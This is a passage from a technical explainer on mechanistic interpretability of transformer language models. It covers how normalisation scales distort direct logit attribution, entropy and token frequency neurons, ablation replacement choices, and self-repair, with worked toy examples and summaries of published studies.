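$$\frac{g_t \cdot x}{s} - \frac{g_t \cdot (x-c)}{s'} \;=\; \frac{g_t \cdot c}{s} \;-\; g_t \cdot (x-c)\left(\frac{1}{s'} - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

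The first term on the right is the frozen-scale contribution. The second term accounts for the rest of the stream, which the model would have divided by $s'$ instead of $s$. Finding $s'$ doesn't require another run of the model, because for a stream with $d$ coordinates

$$s'^2 = s^2 - \frac{2\,x\cdot c - c\cdot c}{d}$$

With LayerNorm, one first subtracts the mean from both $x$ and $c$.

In the toy model, neuron A contributes (4, 2, 0, 0) to a stream of (8, 4, 1, 12). Removing A changes $s'^2$ to 56.25 − (80 − 20)/4 = 41.25, so $s'$ is about 6.42. The logit of "Paris" falls from 1.067 to 4 / 6.42 = 0.623. This is a fall of 0.444, compared with 0.533 if the scale is frozen. The fall is smaller because the rest of the stream is divided by a smaller scale, which increases its contribution to the logit. This effect is one source of the self-repair seen in ablation experiments.

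The table gives both figures for "Paris" for every piece of the toy stream.

| Piece removed | Frozen scale | Recomputed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.533 | 0.444 |
| Neuron B | 0 | −0.711 |
| Everything else | 0.533 | 0.442 |
| Sum | 1.067 | 0.175 |

Only the values in the frozen-scale column add up to the logit, so that column is the right choice for dividing a logit among its sources. The recomputed column shows how the logit would change if one piece were missing, and these changes need not add up to the logit.

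The gap can be much wider. If B is silent, the stream is (8, 4, 1, 0) and its scale is 4.5. A's frozen-scale contribution to "Paris" is then 4 / 4.5 = 0.889, but removing A lowers the logit by only 0.032. A supplies half of the stream along the tokens' unembedding directions, so removing it leaves (4, 2, 1, 0), which is about half as long but points in nearly the same direction, and normalisation discards the length. The example is extreme, because a real neuron is one of thousands and will hardly ever supply such a large share.

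In an RMSNorm model, freezing the scale still gives the correct ranking of the tokens after the removal. The true logits are the frozen-scale logits multiplied by $s/s'$, which is the same for every token, so only the distances between them are wrong. LayerNorm's shift $\beta$ complicates this a little, because the model adds it after dividing by the scale.

### Small contributions can have large relative errors

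One might expect the error to vanish for a neuron that contributes very little. In absolute terms it does. For a small $c$, the effect on the logit $z_t$ is approximately

$$\frac{g_t\cdot c}{s} \;-\; z_t\,\frac{x\cdot c}{x\cdot x}$$

Both terms shrink in proportion to $c$, so the error as a share of the true effect may not shrink. For neuron A it grows from 20% when A is removed entirely to 51% when its activation is lowered only from 2 to 1.8. The smaller change moves the logit by 0.035, while the frozen-scale estimate is 0.053.

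The error from freezing the scale depends on how far the neuron's output points along the residual stream, measured by $x \cdot c$, so the frozen scale is a good approximation when the output is nearly perpendicular to the stream. The error also grows with the logit. After centring, the tokens with the largest logits are the ones the model favours, which are usually the ones a researcher wants to explain.

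### Entropy neurons

Neuron B's frozen-scale contribution is zero for every token. Yet with B active, the gap between the logits of "Paris" and "London" is 0.533, and with B silent it is 0.889. B lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.62 to 0.51 without changing the order of the tokens. The usual measure of such a loss of confidence is the entropy of the predicted distribution,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

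which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. B raises it from 0.91 to 1.03, where the maximum for three tokens is 1.10.

Neurons much like B exist in trained models. Katz and Belinkov noticed some in GPT-2 in 2023 and guessed that they add a constant bias to the stream. Gurnee and colleagues found them independently and named them entropy neurons, because artificially raising their activations changed the output's entropy more than raising those of other neurons did. Stolfo and colleagues then worked out the mechanism and studied what the neurons do on ordinary text.

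Stolfo and colleagues searched the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, where no later layer can respond to a neuron's output. For each neuron, they computed the length of its output weight vector and the variance, across the vocabulary, of the cosine between that vector and each token's unembedding row. A low variance means that the neuron shifts all logits by about the same amount, which softmax cancels. A few neurons had very low variance but long output vectors. Weight decay during training should have shrunk these vectors if they did nothing, so the researchers took their length as a sign that the neurons matter in some way that their projections onto the vocabulary don't show.

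### Directions that no token reads

GPT-2 Small has far more tokens in its vocabulary than coordinates in its residual stream, so every direction in the stream could affect some token's logit. A singular value decomposition of the matrix that maps the stream to the logits tests whether every direction does. It finds 768 perpendicular directions in the stream and a singular value for each, which is the size of the change in the logits from a step of length one in that direction. Directions with a singular value of exactly zero span the null space of the matrix, and whatever a neuron writes there has no direct effect on any logit.

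In GPT-2 Small the singular values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th. That leaves about a dozen directions that hardly any token reads, an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into it. Stolfo and colleagues measured this as

$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w_i \rVert}{\lVert w_i \rVert}$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the directions with the 12 smallest singular values. A random vector in 768 dimensions would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125, and a vector entirely inside the effective null space has a $\rho$ of 1.

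The weights can identify candidate entropy neurons, although a list of top tokens can't. The candidates have output weight vectors with a large norm and a high $\rho$, and one can compute both quantities without running the model.

It is odd that training leaves a dozen directions almost unused. Stolfo and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, which randomly sets some coordinates to zero during training and so encourages the model to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream during training. The dropout version's unembedding had lower singular values in general, with the biggest difference in roughly the ten smallest. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and it shows an effect on the unembedding rather than on the neurons.

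### Testing the route through the scale

A near-zero projection and a large weight norm are only indirect evidence for the mechanism. To test it, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and recorded the absolute change in the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the correct next token). They measured this once with the normalisation scale recomputed (the total effect) and once with it frozen (the direct effect).

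The test used 25,600 tokens of web text and compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer. For the random neurons, the direct and total effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

In GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, the scale accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect, measured as one minus the ratio of direct to total effect. In the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, it accounts for only 30% to 40%. Much of the effect of even the strongest entropy neurons in those models is direct, so a neuron can be more or less of an entropy neuron. The ratio isn't a true share, because it can fall below zero when the direct effect and the effect through the scale oppose each other, as they do for neuron A when B is silent.

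In LLaMA2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues also found that ablating the entropy neurons changed the entropy but rarely the top token, as one would expect of neurons that multiply all the logits by a common factor.

The weights alone don't determine whether an entropy neuron makes the model more or less confident. In the formula for $s'$, the neuron lengthens the stream if $2\,x \cdot c$ is greater than $c \cdot c$ and shortens it otherwise. B lengthens the toy stream because nothing else writes to coordinate 4. If other components had already written −12 there, B's +12 would cancel it, the scale would fall, and B would make the model more confident.

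### Repeated text

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is one of the strongest entropy neurons, and it makes the model less confident. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average and measured the loss on each token. The neuron slightly raises the loss where the model is right and prevents very high losses where the model is confidently wrong. In one example, GPT-2 is nearly certain that "otherapy" comes after "Mes", but the prediction is wrong, and the neuron's high activation reduces the loss.

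Repeated text is useful for studying this because language models become very confident when a passage occurs a second time. Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues doubled passages of 100 tokens and measured the activations of the six entropy neurons during the second half. The average activation of four neurons changed considerably. When the researchers stopped neuron 2378 from rising above its average in the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The entropy fell by up to 20% on natural text with repeated six-token phrases.

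Neuron 2870, another of the six, is strongly active only at the start of a repeat. Caution makes most sense there, because after "Mr. Smith" has appeared once, a second "Mr." may well introduce somebody else.

Forcing the most important induction head to attend only to the first token, which in effect switches it off, lowered neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average output during repeats left the activation at about 8. That average no longer contains information about which token comes next, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to the fact that a repeat is under way. This signal probably reaches the neuron through other components, since the induction heads' direct contribution to its activation often had the wrong sign.

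### When the stream gets shorter

The scale can also raise confidence, as Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, found in 45 tiny transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The models read groups of three symbols. One symbol stands for a cause with two possible values, and the other two stand for effects, each of which agrees with the cause with a fixed probability $p$. After the model has seen one effect, the log-odds of the matching cause should be

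$$\lambda = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and after two effects that agree they should be $2\lambda$. For $p = 0.8$ that means going from 1.39 to 2.77.

Most of the increase in log-odds from one effect to two that agree comes from the final LayerNorm. After attention, the coordinate that represents the model's belief has about the same value in both cases, so it records the direction of the evidence but not the amount. The stream is shorter after two effects than after one, so the LayerNorm divides by a smaller number. On combinations withheld from training, the stream shrank only 67% as much, and the log-odds fell short of $2\lambda$.

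Applying the scale from the first case to the second would leave out most of the increase in confidence. Using each text's own scale gives the right totals, but it credits the increase entirely to the components that write towards the answer, and not to those that shortened the stream. These models are far too small to show how common this is in large ones, although the arithmetic is the same.

### Token frequency neurons

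A model can also lower its confidence without using the scale, by moving its prediction towards the overall token frequencies in text, a sensible default when the next token is hard to predict. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues confirmed that less confident predictions tend to lie closer to the token frequencies, then looked for neurons that control how close they lie. They chose this model because its training text is public, which let them count the tokens.

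They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average, which gives a vector $v$ with one entry per token. Adding a positive multiple of $v$ to the logits makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely. As in the test for entropy neurons, they set each neuron in the last layer to its average activation and measured the change in the loss twice. This time the second measurement undid only the part of the change that lay along $v$. If $l$ are the original logits and $l'$ the logits after ablation, the corrected logits are

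$$l' + \frac{(l - l')\cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

This correction should make little difference for most neurons, but it removed much of the effect for a group that Stolfo and colleagues call token frequency neurons. Ablating these neurons also changed the distance between the model's prediction and the token frequencies about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. The researchers also found token frequency neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, though in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a much larger effect on that distance.

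Unlike an entropy neuron, a token frequency neuron shows up in a weight projection if one compares the whole projection with $v$ rather than reading only the top ten tokens. But the sign is easy to misread. When the activation of neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M rises, predictions move towards the token frequencies, even though the neuron's output weights suppress common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues explain this by a bias in the model, which on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so moving closer to the true frequencies means making common tokens less likely. One can't infer this effect from the neuron's weights alone, because it depends on what the rest of the model predicts.

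Neuron 417's effect on confidence also depends on the text. Ablating it made the model more confident on ordinary text where the model's top token was correct, but undoing the rise in the neuron's activation on doubled passages made the model less confident.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If a model had no final normalisation layer, the scale would be constant and the frozen-scale contribution would be exact. Baroni and colleagues built such models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation in GPT-2's LayerNorms with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. An extra term in the loss encouraged the final stream to have the same standard deviation at every position. The procedure took 300 to 800 training steps and worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. On filtered test data, the loss was 0.03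 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model with LayerNorm.

They then measured the error from freezing the scale. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens, they calculated the head's contribution to the correct token's logit with the scale frozen. They compared this with the true effect, which is the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recomputed the scale. The average error was 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorms, the error was 58%. Without LayerNorm, it was 0%, because the two formulas are then identical.

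These figures are for attention heads. Baroni and colleagues did not measure the error for neurons.

Removing LayerNorm also disabled the entropy neurons. In the original GPT-2 Medium, setting any of the top three to its average activation raised the loss, but in the version without LayerNorm it had no effect. The neurons still had large output weights, low variance across tokens and their place in the effective null space. Someone inspecting only the new model's weights would therefore still identify them as entropy neurons, although they no longer affect the loss.

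The models without LayerNorm are overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The disabled entropy neurons probably explain only part of this. Ablating the top three in the original GPT-2 Medium lowers the entropy by a little over 3%, while the full drop is nearly 12%. Further training alone can also make a model more confident. In GPT-2 XL, the entropy fell from 2.396 to 2.381 in the version without LayerNorm, and to 2.358 in the version that had the same training but kept LayerNorm.

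Removing LayerNorm makes a neuron's direct contribution exact, but it didn't make attribution patching more accurate when Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 prompts. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would respond to a change inside the model. Its errors must therefore come mostly from other nonlinear steps, although researchers had considered LayerNorm a major source.

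### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Stolfo and colleagues found no significant difference between frozen and recomputed scales for ordinary neurons, and Baroni and colleagues found an error of about half for attention heads. Part of the confusion is in the vocabulary. Stolfo and colleagues' "direct effect" holds the scale fixed, while Baroni and colleagues' "direct effect" recomputes it. The measurements also differ in ways that could account for the results:

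- **Averaging.** The neuron study averages the size of each effect over all positions and then compares the averages. The head study compares the two figures position by position. If the frozen scale gives effects of 1 and 3 at two positions where the true effects are 3 and 1, the averages agree perfectly and the position-by-position error is 100%.
- **Baseline.** Stolfo and colleagues replace an activation with its average, so a neuron's constant output drops out. Baroni and colleagues subtract a head's whole output. If part of that output is the same on every text, it may well point along the average stream, which is where the frozen scale does worst.
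- **Target.** Changes in the loss don't include a shift that is equal for all tokens. The logit of a single token does include it, unless one centres the unembedding first.
- **Depth.** The neurons were all in the last layer and the heads were in every layer. Later layers may cancel some of what an early head writes. Subtracting the head's output from the final stream then leaves the cancelling vector behind, which can make the stream longer.

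Neither study separates these explanations. Until somebody repeats the head experiment with neurons, the safest reading is that a frozen scale is adequate for estimating a neuron's typical effect over many positions but may be quite inaccurate at any single one. Recomputing the scale takes only a dot product and a vector length, so there is little reason not to report the effect under both the frozen and the recomputed scale.

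### The final layer is the one that matters here

GPT-2 Small has 25 LayerNorms, two in each of its 12 blocks and one at the end. Only the last one appears in the formula for a direct contribution. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) shows that this final LayerNorm also plays a separate role in training.

With a final normalisation layer, a small step along the stream's own direction doesn't change the loss, because normalisation discards the stream's length. The pieces of the stream add up to the stream itself, so if each piece is lengthened by the same small fraction and the scale is recomputed, their separate effects must add up to zero, to first order. A measure that recomputes the scale therefore can't divide a logit into shares the way one that freezes the scale can.

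Without the final normalisation layer, a residual stream with a larger norm produces larger logits. Once the correct token has the highest logit, scaling up the logits always reduces the loss, so training keeps increasing them. Kanavalau and colleagues saw the logits grow rapidly when they removed this layer from small models trained on simple stories. Adding a loss term that tied the stream's norm to a fixed value largely stopped the growth. With that term in place, removing only the internal normalisation layers raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and removing all the normalisation layers raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%.

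After Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL, its average loss on unfiltered test data was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Nearly all of that loss came from three samples containing characters, such as tabs and form feeds, that were missing from the text used for the extra training. On these samples the model became extremely confident in wrong predictions. A final normalisation layer prevents this by fixing the length of the vector that the unembedding multiplies, which limits how large a logit can get. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed every LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL with their own method, the loss on the same dataset was 2.65.

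A model described as "normalisation-free" may still have some normalisation layers, so it is important to know which ones were removed when interpreting its neurons. The version that Kanavalau and colleagues recommend keeps the final normalisation layer. It runs up to 1.18 times as fast, but its neurons' direct contributions still have the same scale problem, and its design does not prevent entropy neurons from working.

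Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 normalisation layers from a model of GPT-2 Small's size with a modified attention mechanism and piecewise-linear neurons. The loss rose by only 0.0087, but the model had 5,000 extra training steps, which may have offset part of the increase. Its logits are a fixed linear function of the final residual stream plus a constant, so a neuron's direct contribution can be calculated exactly. Somani uses this to calculate how far the final stream can move before the model's choice between two tokens changes. A model like this is convenient for checking a method, but it is not the original model, so a finding about one of its neurons needs a second check in the version with LayerNorm.

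### Models that normalise the MLP output

Gemma-2 normalises both the input and the output of each MLP layer, while OLMo-2 normalises only the output. Placing normalisation around a layer in this way is called Peri-LN. Kanavalau and colleagues describe its purpose as balancing the growth of the residual stream against the flow of gradients in training.

To include the extra scale in a neuron's contribution, let $m = \sum_i a_i w_i$ be the layer's raw output, $r$ its root mean square, and $\gamma_{\text{out}}$ the gain of the output normalisation. Neuron $i$ adds $\gamma_{\text{out}} \odot a_i w_i / r$ to the stream, and its frozen-scale contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

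$$\frac{a_i \times \big[(\gamma \odot u_t)\cdot(\gamma_{\text{out}} \odot w_i)\big]}{r\, s}$$

The shares still add up if we freeze both $r$ and $s$. But $r$ depends far more strongly than $s$ on the other neurons in the layer, because a single layer's output is a much smaller sum than the whole stream.

Suppose A and B are the only active neurons in such a layer, with a gain of one. The raw output is (4, 2, 0, 12), $r$ is 6.40, and A adds 0.62 to coordinate 1 of the stream. If B is inactive, the raw output is (4, 2, 0, 0), $r$ falls to 2.24, and A adds 1.79. A's contribution almost triples, although its activation and weights are the same in both cases. Normalisation fixes the length of the layer's output, so one neuron's output can shrink another's contribution.

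An activation of 4 in Gemma-2 therefore means little without the value of $r$ at that position, because the layer would add exactly the same vector if every activation in it doubled. A neuron that writes into the effective null space can shrink the contributions of the other neurons in its layer, on top of any effect on the final scale. In OLMo-2, the MLP also takes the residual stream as input without normalising it first, so a component that lengthens the stream directly changes the activations of neurons in the next layer.

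We don't yet know how entropy neurons behave in models that normalise their MLP outputs, such as Gemma-2. Stolfo and colleagues tested Gemma 2B, the two-billion-parameter model from the first Gemma generation. That model doesn't normalise its MLP outputs, so their result can't be assumed to hold for Gemma-2.

### Soft-capped logits

Gemma-2 has one more step after the unembedding. It passes every logit through

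$$\tilde z_t = 30\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{z_t}{30}\right)$$

which leaves small logits almost unchanged and keeps all of them between −30 and 30. This is called soft-capping. It doesn't change the order of the tokens, but the capped logits are no longer a sum of contributions. A neuron that adds a little to an uncapped logit of 5 passes on 97% of it to the capped logit. At an uncapped logit of 30, it passes on only 42%.

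Soft-capping also breaks the rule that only differences between logits matter. Two tokens with uncapped logits of 30 and 20 are 5.4 apart after capping. If a neuron adds 5 to both, the capped logits are only 4.2 apart, and the first token becomes less probable relative to the second. So a neuron in Gemma-2 could regulate confidence by raising or lowering all logits together, without using the normalisation scale or the null space.

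Centring the unembedding removes any contribution that shifts every logit equally. With soft-capping, such a shift can change the probabilities, so centring is no longer a harmless change to the model, though it can still be useful for displaying a projection. To measure a neuron's effect on the probabilities, one should sum the uncentred contributions before the cap, where they are still additive, then apply the cap and the softmax to the total with and without the neuron.

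## Testing a contribution by switching the neuron off

A neuron's direct contribution to a logit, even when calculated exactly, can differ greatly from the effect of removing the neuron. Later layers take the neuron's output as input and may use it to compute something else, cancel it, or produce more of the same thing when it is missing. To measure the effect with these responses included, one changes the neuron's activation, runs the rest of the model, and compares the new prediction with the original.

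### The procedure

1. Run the model on a text and record the target, such as the difference between two logits.
2. Run it on the same text again, but replace the neuron's activation with another value and let everything downstream recompute.
3. Subtract the second value of the target from the first. This is the neuron's total effect, and it is positive if the neuron supported the target.
4. Compute the direct contribution relative to the same replacement value, and compare the two.

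The last step is easy to get wrong because a direct contribution is usually measured relative to an activation of zero. Neuron A of the toy model contributes 0.533 to the logit of "Paris" relative to zero, but only 0.133 relative to an average activation of 1.5. Someone who ablated A to that average with the scale frozen, and compared the resulting drop of 0.133 with 0.533, would conclude that later layers had made up for three quarters of the lost contribution, even if they had made up for none of it.

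Ablation also detects effects that a neuron's direct contribution doesn't include, such as those of a neuron at an earlier position whose output reaches the prediction through attention. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that about 1% of a model's neurons were enough for an 80% success rate on addition problems, with all other neurons held at their average activations. Around 700 of these 4,587 neurons accounted for 80% of the group's direct effect. Most of the rest of the group probably matter because later components use their outputs.

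In the same experiments, ablating some neurons raised the average logit difference but lowered accuracy. The suggested explanation is that these ablations raised the logit difference a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others. The results for individual prompts are therefore worth keeping along with the average.

Each neuron needs its own run, which is why researchers often estimate total effects from gradients instead.

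### Choosing the replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage an ablation can do, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the neuron carried about this text, and only this damage measures how much the model depended on the neuron. Spoofing happens when the replacement value carries information of its own. The model may then process the text as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

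The simplest replacements for a neuron's activation are zero and its average. Resampling uses the activation from a randomly chosen text. The replacement can also come from a matched text, which keeps most of the original wording but changes the detail in question. Li and Janson add optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least damage on average. They find it by gradient descent, but a single neuron's activation is one number, so trying a range of values would also work. No constant carries information about the text, so any damage beyond what the optimal constant does must come from spoofing.

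Li and Janson compared these methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small. In their prompts, two people go to a store, one gives something away, and the model has to name the other. The middle column of the table shows the median over components.

| Replacement | Damage from the optimal constant as a share of the damage measured | Rank correlation with matched-text ablation |
|---|---|---|
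| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random text | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Spoofing accounted for almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component. The figures may not apply to a single neuron, because its output is much smaller than that of a head or a layer, but the argument against using zero doesn't depend on those figures. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that nothing makes zero a neutral value for components in general, so it repeats its main experiments with averages.

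Zeroing also tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head in Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The final normalisation scale fell on 100% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with zero, 98.75% when it was replaced with its average, and 90.66% when it was resampled.

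For single neurons in gated models, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the replacements on one axis. They use pairs of statements that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the first statement and $a'$ on its partner, with $m$ halfway between, then replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

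A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's activation. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting the activation to zero is then a dose of −2, which gives the model a stronger signal of falsehood than the false statement does, instead of just removing the signal that the statement is true.

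Replacing the neuron's activation with its average gives a dose of about zero over a balanced set of statements, but not for every pair. If a pair's two activations are nearly equal, an average even slightly off their midpoint gives a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as far from zero as 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set is about equally likely to leave the signal alone or reverse it, so it requires many draws.

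The best replacement for a neuron's activation is its value on a matched text, if a natural one exists. Otherwise, its average activation is a reasonable default. Setting a gated neuron to zero can remove either a positive or a negative contribution, so interpreting the result requires checking the original activation.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

GELU-4L is a small transformer with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, searched it for components whose output later components consistently remove. (The 2024 workshop version goes by Janiak and colleagues, because it lists the same four names in a different order.) They describe the process in four steps:

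1. An early component writes a direction to the residual stream.
2. Components in the following layers use it.
3. A later component removes it by writing its negative.
4. Later components store something else in the freed direction, or the unembedding reads it.

They studied the first three steps for one attention head in layer 0. If $c$ is the head's output and $x$ is the stream at some later point, then the share of the output still present is

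$$\frac{x \cdot c}{c \cdot c}$$

Across 300 texts, the median share was about 1 after layers 0 and 1, then fell close to zero after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those heads wrote in the opposite direction, and the median sum of their shares was −0.903.

This alone doesn't show that the six heads respond to the early one, since all of them could be responding to something else in the text. Dao and colleagues therefore subtracted the early head's output from the input that determines what the layer-2 heads write. They left the inputs that determine where those heads attend unchanged, and every other component still received the early head's output. The removal largely stopped, so it depends on the layer-2 heads reading that output.

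When a later component removes most of a neuron's output, direct attribution gives the two large contributions with opposite signs. In the toy model, neuron A adds 0.533 to the logit of "Paris". If a later component removes nine tenths of A's output, that component contributes −0.48. Both numbers are correct terms in the sum, but together they add only 0.053, and without A the later component would have had nothing to remove. Someone who read them separately would conclude that A strongly raises the logit of "Paris" and that another part of the model strongly lowers it.

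In GELU-4L, the early head's contribution to the difference between the top two tokens correlated only weakly with that of the six later heads (−0.159), perhaps because the later heads also do unrelated work. The correlation was −0.716 when Dao and colleagues kept only the part of the later heads' output that came from reading the early head's output.

Dao and colleagues also built four prompts on which the early head's contribution is misleading. One describes looking in a cupboard, either on the top or on the "bottom", and the head appears to help the model predict "bottom". But its contribution stayed about the same when they gave the head unrelated text of the same length. The head seems to carry information about position, so it is very unlikely to affect the choice between "bottom" and "top". The same test greatly reduced the high contributions of four other heads on these prompts.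 Dao and colleagues chose the prompts to be misleading, so the results don't show how often a head's contribution misleads.

The test also works for neurons. One takes $c = a_i w_i$ and computes the share of $c$ still present after each later layer. Other components may write along the same direction by chance, so the share just before the neuron's layer should be the zero point.

### Larger models

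GELU-4L is tiny, but removal of this kind also occurs in large models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tends to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally long, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one wrote. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and MLP layers do most of the removal. It is absent in GPT-2 and Phi, so experience with GPT-2 may make direct contributions in early layers seem more reliable than they are in other models.

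Patrawala and colleagues tested for a causal effect by scaling one layer's output before the next layer received it. Doubling the output made the next layer's output oppose it more. When they deleted it instead, the next layer's output tended to point in the same direction as the deleted output, especially early in the model.

The average of −0.2 combines very different effects on different directions. Patrawala and colleagues used derivatives of the second layer to examine the 50 directions in which the first layer's output was strongest, which together account for a little over 15% of that output's variance. The second layer removed some of them almost completely and strengthened others by about half. An individual neuron's output could belong to either group or to neither.

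The weights give a partial hint about which neurons do the removing, because a neuron whose output weights point against its input weights tends to remove the direction it reads. Gerstner and Schütze found that the median cosine between input and output weights is positive in the early layers of all 12 gated models they tested and negative in the last layers. The opposition between neighbouring layers is strongest before those last layers. Both can be true because a layer can remove a direction through many neurons, even if each one writes a different direction from the one it reads.

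### Self-repair

Later components can also make up for an ablated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then recorded how each later layer's direct effect changed.

Another attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, and some later MLP layers lowered the answer's logit less than they had. At middle depths, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, they explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response, and almost all of it came from MLP layers that lowered the answer less. Training hadn't used dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

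The total effect of ablating a neuron can be zero because another component always cancels the neuron's contribution, or because a backup component replaces it only when it is missing. The ablation result alone can't distinguish these cases, but the unmodified run can. In that run, the cancelling component has a negative contribution and the backup has none.

Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing the head lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

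Many heads in the later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. The same head could have almost no self-repair on one token and, on another, more than its direct effect, so that removing it helped the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects that did not clearly correlate with the effects of removing it. An average repair rate therefore can't be used to correct a single measurement.

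Part of this recovery needs no later layer, because removing a head often shrinks the final normalisation scale, which boosts the remaining contributions. If the head adds 0.5 to a token whose centred logit is 15, a 2% smaller scale restores more than half of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this change in scale restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They counted values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%, and regard the result as a rough indication.

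Individual neurons account for another part of the compensation. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, a single neuron in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases. Such neurons had often been counteracting the head's output and did so less after the ablation. The neurons that compensate most also vary between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Small changes in many other neurons, in both directions, mostly cancelled out.

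Ablation can understate a neuron's contribution to a logit, and direct attribution can overstate it. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the first one's output, subtracts 0.7. Direct attribution gives the first neuron 1, the amount it added directly. Ablation gives it 0.3, the amount the logit would drop if that neuron were switched off.

### Neurons that already push the other way

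Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, at least for the neurons they studied. In their account, the opposition exists before any ablation, and removing a neuron only releases that opposition.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all gated models, on judging statements true or false. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that support the right answer. Giving these neurons their activations from the partner statement reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%, which they take as the core's share of the effect. But a swap reverses the signal, which should reduce the margin about twice as much as removing the signal if the response is linear, so the core's share may be closer to a quarter.

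They then selected 81 later components, mostly MLP neurons, whose weight projections had words for truth or falsehood at either end. For each component $r$, they measured its contribution to the margin at several doses of the core and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81. It was negative for 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for the other 16. The lines also predicted the contributions at doses not used in the fit, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switches on only when the core fails would have produced a flat line followed by a jump.

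Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, one of the counterweights, lowers the margin by 1.42 on true statements in the unmodified model. After the swap, it raises the margin by 0.47, which offsets 17% of the loss caused by the swap. The corresponding neuron in Llama-3-8B supplies less than 2% of the remaining margin, so the size of the effect differs a lot between models.

The better a later component's input weights align with the core neuron's output weights, the steeper the component's slope tends to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the alignment doesn't determine whether the component will oppose the core neuron or support it, so finding that out requires an intervention.

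In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the normalisation scale explained at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons examined, far less than Rushing and Nanda found for heads. The two results are compatible because swapping a neuron's activation for another natural value doesn't necessarily shorten the stream, while deleting a large output usually does. Ahmad and colleagues warn against applying their figure to deletion.

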